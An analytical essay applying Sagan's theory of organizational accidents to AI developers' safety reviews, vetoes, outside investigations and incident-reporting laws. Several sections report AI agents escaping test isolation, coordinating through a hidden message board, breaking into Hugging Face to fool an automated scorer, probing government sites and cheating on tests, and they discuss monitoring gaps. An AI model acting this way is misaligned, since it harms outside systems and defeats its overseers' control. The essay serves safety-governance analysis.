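It is not clear who made the decision. In the incident report, quoted by IANS in *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI writes only that "we" decided. Under the Preparedness Framework, the leadership has the final say on safeguards. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary by the website ai-today.org, reports that OpenAI said the pause hurt it competitively, but gives no figure. According to 北京商报, ChatGPT and the public API kept running, so the company lost research time but kept its sales.

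OpenAI twice stopped its most valuable research, the second time over a less serious incident than the first. This contradicts an unqualified version of the theory, in which powerful people never accept a significant loss for the sake of safety.

Sagan's actual claim is harder to refute, because outside pressure had made it riskier for the company to continue. The Senate was already investigating the Hugging Face breach. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. A leader worried only about the company's position might also have paused. But a defender of Sagan who accepts that explanation should have to specify in advance how much pressure produces a pause, because otherwise the theory will fit any outcome.

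The pauses are evidence that OpenAI's leaders were willing to stop, but they show less about who has power when people disagree, which is mainly what the theory is about. It would be much stronger evidence against the theory if work stopped when the safety staff wanted to stop and the leadership wanted to continue.

OpenAI has since described procedures that could produce such a case. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides its safeguards into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and a model must pass a review before moving to the next stage. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the post, adds that work stops automatically if monitoring finds that a model in training has reached the internet.

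For other alarms, people still have to decide whether to intervene. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of that decision, and also halts it if the system itself fails. This fixes the mechanical part of what went wrong on 20 September. The 35 seconds start once someone has decided, so they don't include any time that person spends worrying about the consequences of a false alarm. The August rules addressed this by making a pause the default. OpenAI's safety, security and research teams are expected to stop an activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

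### Why more reviewers may not mean more safety

After the attacks of September 2001, experts urged the US government to put more guards at nuclear facilities. Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) gives three reasons why this could make the facilities less secure. The first is common-mode failure. Each additional guard might be an insider who helps the attackers, and one insider can defeat all the other guards. If each guard had a hypothetical 1 per cent chance of being an insider, a force of 10 would have about a 10 per cent chance of containing at least one, and a force of 20 about 18 per cent. The second reason is social shirking, in which each guard relaxes because others are watching. The third is overcompensation, in which managers who feel well protected take larger risks.

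Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, suggested more ways in which a larger force might perform worse, including by damaging guards' belief that they are valued members of a team. But he stressed, as Sagan had acknowledged, that such arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful thought. More guards may still bring a substantial benefit.

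Release reviews at an AI developer have a similar problem. Suppose three reviewers examine each model, any one can block it, and each misses 10 per cent of unsafe releases. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss an unsafe release 0.1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Now suppose a shared pressure, such as a rival's launch the same week, leads all three to approve in 5 per cent of cases. The joint miss rate rises to about 5.1 per cent (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001). These numbers, and those in the table, are illustrative.

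| Arrangement | Unsafe releases that get through |
| --- | --- |
| Three independent reviewers | 0.1% |
| Three reviewers, with shared pressure in 5% of cases | 5.1% |
| Six reviewers under the same pressure | 5.0% |
| Three reviewers, one of them immune to the pressure | 0.6% |
| The same, but leaders override a lone objection half the time | 4.1% |

Doubling the number of reviewers barely reduces the danger, but freeing one reviewer from the pressure removes most of it. Most of that benefit is lost if leaders habitually override a reviewer who is the only one to object.

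Testing the reviewers one at a time might not expose the problem. If each missed 10 per cent of unsafe releases, and half of those misses came from the shared pressure, each would look as good as an independent reviewer with the same miss rate, but about 5 per cent of unsafe releases would still get past all three. A company would have to check how often the reviewers miss the same cases.

Reviewers can share weaknesses other than a deadline. They may all rely on the same test results or depend on one executive for their budgets. OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. If the defending models come from the same training process as the models they watch, a flaw in that process could affect both.

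### Employees who can leave

Sagan's theory could be a poor guide to AI developers because their employees have more ways to act on their objections than members of a military command do. In 1962, the 28th Air Division protested against an order it thought unsafe, then complied. An engineer at an AI company can resign, speak to the press or join a competitor, often within weeks and for similar pay. Skilled researchers are scarce, so a company that ignores its safety staff risks losing people it cannot easily replace.

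The events of November 2023 confirm that employees have this power, but they used it then to reverse a decision by the body responsible for oversight. The threat to leave serves whatever most of the staff want, and most of them hold shares. A few dozen safety researchers have much less leverage than 700 colleagues acting together.

Resignation also removes the people most worried about the organization's work, and their successors may be more comfortable with the risks. A researcher who joins a rival may make that company safer or may simply help it catch up. Public criticism has fewer drawbacks, because it gives outsiders information that the company might soften in its own reports. But companies can discourage it. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreements had barred former employees from criticizing the company, under threat of losing shares they had already earned.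 OpenAI dropped the terms after the report.

Employees' freedom to leave spreads power more widely at AI developers than in an air force, so anyone applying Sagan's theory to these companies has to count employees as a powerful group. The theory would predict good results from this freedom when employees' interests favour caution, and worse results just before a large share sale.

### Independent reporting lines and vetoes

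Barkett and colleagues recommend that safety staff report through structures insulated from release schedules. These staff could delay or halt a release, and managers under pressure to ship could not overrule them. The paper relies on Vaughan's theory, but the proposal arguably fits Sagan's better, because a new reporting line helps when somebody is worried about a defect and has a reason to keep quiet, but does little when everyone sincerely sees the defect as normal. OpenAI's advisory group falls short of the proposal because the company's leadership can reject its recommendations.

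The people under review may come to influence the veto holder, a problem known as capture. Barkett and colleagues give the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and again in 2019. Boeing employees acting as representatives of the Federal Aviation Administration did much of the safety analysis that the agency nominally oversaw. When the agency's own engineers objected, its managers overruled them. The agency had full legal power to refuse certification, but this power was of little use once the people exercising it had come to trust the company.

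A veto holder at an AI developer can be captured quietly. The chief executive may appoint the veto holder and set the size of the team, and a person who blocks one important release may expect not to be reappointed. A veto can also be too powerful to use, since stopping a flagship model might cost billions and provoke a confrontation like the one in 2023. The authority to delay a release for a few weeks while someone investigates is weaker, but its holder would probably use it more often. Sagan's 2004 paper suggests that product teams may also take less care because catching problems has become someone else's job.

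Outside reviewers are one way to reduce dependence on the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that four organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company, under protocols that cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. In September, before this arrangement began, Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried to hack into a Department of Education website, though OpenAI did not confirm this. If Transluce keeps publishing such findings now that OpenAI controls its access, that would be a good sign of independence.

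Another approach is to make stopping the default. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, OpenAI proposed that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The people who want to continue would then have to show that the run is safe, and objectors would no longer have to prove that it is dangerous. OpenAI calls full safety cases, meaning comprehensive arguments from evidence, an "aspirational north star". Somebody must still judge whether the documentation is good enough, so it still matters who appoints that person.

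None of these arrangements removes the pressure from rivals, since an internal veto has no effect on other companies. OpenAI has proposed common safety checks for all leading developers, arguing that a company that holds back alone can fall behind. Agreement among competitors also carries legal risks. TechSpot reports that public calls for a slowdown by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

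A company that wanted outsiders to believe in its veto could publish how often the reviewer holding it objected, how often leaders went ahead anyway, and their written reasons for doing so. A year without objections would be hard to interpret, since it could mean that the releases were safe or that the reviewer had learned not to object. A few costly objections that leaders disliked but obeyed would be much more convincing.

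## Safety culture and learning from failures at AI developers

The usual advice to AI developers comes from the optimistic side of the accident debate. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) urges developers to build a strong safety culture, meaning the shared beliefs and habits that govern how an organization's members treat hazards. It cites organizations that run nuclear reactors and aircraft carriers with few accidents. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) gives similar advice, recommending senior roles for safety staff, critical self-evaluation after near misses, and incentives for "curmudgeons", meaning pathologically critical thinkers.

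Kroll and colleagues also warn that safety work can become a ritual. They argue that the hazards were well known before disasters such as *Challenger* and Chernobyl, but social, political and economic factors kept people from acting on them. Under such pressures, staff may treat audits and paperwork as ends in themselves. A culture programme could become a ritual too if a company counted training sessions and staff surveys but did not change who decides whether a risky test continues.

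### Loyalty and mission

Sagan challenges this advice by pointing to the dark side of discipline, in which loyalty and secrecy can protect an organization's reputation at the expense of safety, as when evidence was altered at Malmstrom. People who cover up a failure may sincerely believe that the organization is too important to discredit.

Susan Silbey objects to the word "culture" itself. In a passage that Dekker and Nyce quote, she writes that offering culture as both explanation and remedy "obscures the different interests and power relations enacted in complex organizations". She adds that such talk often makes low-level workers responsible for what the organization does. For example, if an accident happens at a company that tells every engineer to speak up, the engineer who stayed silent looks like the cause, and the manager who made speaking up risky gets less attention.

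Belief in an AI developer's mission might work much like military loyalty, although this is an inference. Employees who think their company is more careful than its rivals could conclude that a damaging disclosure would help a less careful rival take the lead. That makes silence easier to justify than it would be at an oil company, where few people believe that losing business to a competitor endangers humanity. But a mission also gives dissenters a standard to hold their employer to, as Jan Leike did when he left OpenAI in 2024. Belief in the mission probably does the most harm where employees see the mission and the company's success as the same thing.

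### Five steps from warning to remedy

An organization learns from a failure only if its members notice it, report it, investigate it, assign it a cause and change what they do. Sagan argued that interests bias this learning even when leaders are sincere. The entries in the table are inferences from applying his argument to an AI developer.

| Step | Who could gain by distorting it | How |
| --- | --- | --- |
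| Noticing | Teams that want a test or training run finished | Monitor lightly, treat odd behaviour as familiar |
| Reporting | Whoever missed the problem or let it pass, and their manager | Delay the news or soften it |
| Investigating | Executives and company lawyers | Choose the investigators and narrow their questions |
| Assigning cause | Whoever approved the activity | Blame the model, a user or a configuration mistake |
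| Changing practice | Teams that would lose time or computing power | Accept cheap fixes and postpone expensive ones |

OpenAI has published enough about the July 2026 Hugging Face incident for readers to trace it through all five steps. During tests of their hacking ability, AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated reached the internet, coordinated with one another and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

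OpenAI's staff noticed early signs of trouble. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board in late May, and also saw instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the hacking tests. They found the agents using a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. They repaired it, and the tests resumed two days later.

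The reporting went worse. The leaders handling the July outage either did not know about the message board or did not see why it mattered, although other employees had already come across it twice. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data, and did not connect the attack with its own agents until 20 July.

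A reader of Sagan would suspect that somebody had a reason to keep quiet or to keep the run going. OpenAI's account contains no evidence of such a motive and doesn't explain why the earlier sightings didn't reach the people who needed them. Vaughan's normalization of deviance fits at least as well. OpenAI describes cheating on tests as a long-standing problem present in all current frontier models, so employees who saw it constantly may have taken the message board for another instance of it. The on-call staff's messages to each other on 27 June would help to decide between the two explanations.

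OpenAI led the investigation and wrote the report. Its outside lawyers hired experts to help, including the security company CrowdStrike. Companies often hire investigators through lawyers to try to keep the findings out of court, though OpenAI does not give this as its reason.

OpenAI also invited two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of unpaid work on OpenAI's premises. They concentrated on the period from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI's investigation process and planned fixes were out of scope, so they could study what the agents did but not why people had let the tests continue.

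Even so, the outsiders corrected part of OpenAI's account. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the agents were trying to steal solutions from Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out, within hours of finding one another, how to produce the answers. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

### Blaming the model

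An inquiry at an AI developer might blame the model, a user or a configuration mistake, much as inquiries in Sagan's account blame the operator. OpenAI's technical report attributes the agents' behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, great persistence and messages from other agents. About six pages of the report cover the models' misbehaviour, and little more than one covers changes to incident response.

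A model is an awkward scapegoat, however, because it is also the company's product. Blaming an operator spares a company the cost of redesign, but a developer that calls its model misaligned (pursuing goals its developers did not intend) admits to a fault that may take months of retraining to fix. A wrong setting, by comparison, may take an afternoon to correct. The political theory therefore suggests that developers would prefer to blame a setting, especially an outside partner's.

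In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic reports four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems. All four happened in tests built by the same partner, where a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic could have blamed the misconfiguration alone, but in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) it also named a failure of operational security, motivated reasoning by the models, and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

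OpenAI also accepted some of the blame rather than putting it all on its models. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published with the technical report, it writes that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. The technical report says early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the summary says they "should have". More people were likely to read the summary, so its more self-critical wording is hard to reconcile with an effort to protect the company's reputation.

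OpenAI's explanation is weaker on why it did not monitor these tests. It had switched off its usual safety filters to measure the models' full capabilities, which makes sense because a filter that blocks hacking would spoil a test of hacking. But its monitors read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, which does not spoil the measurement in the same way. OpenAI explains that its earlier monitoring had concentrated on other work, and estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. It does not identify who decided to run the most dangerous tests without monitoring.

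### What changed and what outsiders could check

OpenAI tightened isolation, required monitoring of its stronger models' reasoning in training and tests that involve tools, and began writing clearer rules on who can stop a run or approve its restart. When another agent escaped in September, monitoring raised an alert within minutes, whereas OpenAI had taken about a week to learn of the July breach.

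OpenAI was slower to address the human problems than the technical ones. In late August it was still reviewing the "process and operating practices" behind its missed warnings. The delay fits Sagan's expectation that organizations learn lessons late when those lessons affect important people, but it is also easier to specify a new firewall than to work out why a warning wasn't acted on.

| Question | OpenAI's published account | Outside check |
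| --- | --- | --- |
| What did the agents do in the main attack? | Detailed | Wijk and colleagues studied over a thousand transcripts |
| What happened inside Hugging Face? | Detailed timeline | Hugging Face published its own analysis |
| Why did the May sighting not reach the leaders handling the July outage? | No reason given | None published |
| Why did the run continue after 27 June? | Staff advice reported, without reasons | None published |
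| Does the new monitoring work? | Described | METR and Redwood employees attacked it in a separate test |

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI also left out the prompt it gave the agents. The missing reasons matter more for Sagan's theory than the missing prompt, because they would explain decisions by people who had something to lose from stopping. The outside check on OpenAI's monitoring was serious. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood spent three weeks attacking the system and found several new weaknesses.

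### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that claim for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight.

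Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They gave less credit to its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one arose.

Anthropic had left some examples out of the public version of its report. The reviewers saw them and thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The omissions therefore made the company look better, as Sagan would expect. They may also have been justified, because a description of gaps in monitoring could help an attacker, or a future model trained on the text, exploit those gaps. Anthropic would have left out the same examples whether it wanted to protect its reputation or prevent misuse, so readers cannot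 infer its motive from the omissions.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither, even though METR's judgement was unflattering and included the point about the withheld examples. That counts in Anthropic's favour, though the public might never hear of a review that a company had vetoed.

In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team employee-like access. The first results appeared in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions. Readers have to take more on trust than they did with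 the October review, but the assessors saw much more.

Anthropic's stated reason could come from concern about a dangerous race or about market share, and the two concerns may feel the same to an employee committed to the mission.

### Who should investigate

Access by invitation leaves the company with influence over its investigators, because an investigator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be tactful, like the inspector whose pay depends on the production manager. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation* argued that nobody should call the Hugging Face inquiry independent, since OpenAI could redact it and could refuse access in future. This goes too far, given that Wijk and colleagues report no undisclosed redactions that mattered to their conclusions.

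Preparing for outside review can uncover incidents before the reviewers have read anything. Anthropic first disclosed three incidents after searching about 141,000 transcripts. It came across the transcripts containing a fourth in August, while assembling material to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with the ability to run the models involved and analyse the training data. This access would help explain the models' behaviour more than the managers' decisions. To test Sagan's theory, investigators would also need internal messages, records of who could have stopped the run, and confidential interviews. In American transport accidents,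 the National Transportation Safety Board can subpoena such evidence.

### Reporting rules and protection for employees

California, New York and the European Union have each passed laws requiring AI developers to report some incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the accompanying voluntary code of practice allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

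The definitions of a reportable incident may matter more than the deadlines. As enacted, the Californian law covers loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the breach began in a hacking test, so a company could plausibly argue that one of the most important close calls in AI so far was not reportable. The company also makes the first judgement about whether an event qualifies, so reporting depends partly on a party with a stake in the outcome.

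California also protects whistleblowers, but its AI law covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks. An infrastructure engineer who happened to find a message board might have to rely on more general labour law. The AI law requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal channel and update them on what happens to their reports. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

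Whistleblower protection works best when someone knows that a superior is hiding a danger. It would probably not have helped in May or June, when employees apparently noticed something odd but did not consider it a scandal. Confidential no-fault reporting fits that situation better. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a NASA-run system that removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported in time. Because the body that collects the reports is separate from the one that punishes, operators have much less reason to keep quiet.

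It would be hard to keep reports anonymous in a similar system for AI. Thousands of pilots fly the same aircraft, but only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so a specialist could often guess which company a report came from. The system also wouldn't stop executives from favoring a convenient explanation when their company interprets the reports.

### Secrecy and candour

Developers can fairly object to this openness, because details of a break-in can teach others to repeat it and each outside reviewer is another place from which secrets can leak. METR, one such reviewer, disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Publicity may also make employees write less down, especially once lawyers are reading their messages.

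The summer's events give only limited support to the fear about candour. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that other companies quickly pressed OpenAI for more details after its first disclosure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in the following weeks Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing. Publicity about one company seems to have made others more willing to look for such incidents and disclose them, although it may have had the opposite effect on individual engineers, whose caution would be much harder to see.

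Security can justify withholding facts from the public, but it doesn't justify letting the company alone choose which ones. A developer could give an outside reviewer the full record, publish the parts that are safe, and release more once it has fixed the relevant weaknesses. The reviewer could then count how many redacted passages were embarrassing and how many were flattering. If secrecy mainly protects security, the redactions should cover flattering technical details about as often as embarrassing ones of similar sensitivity.
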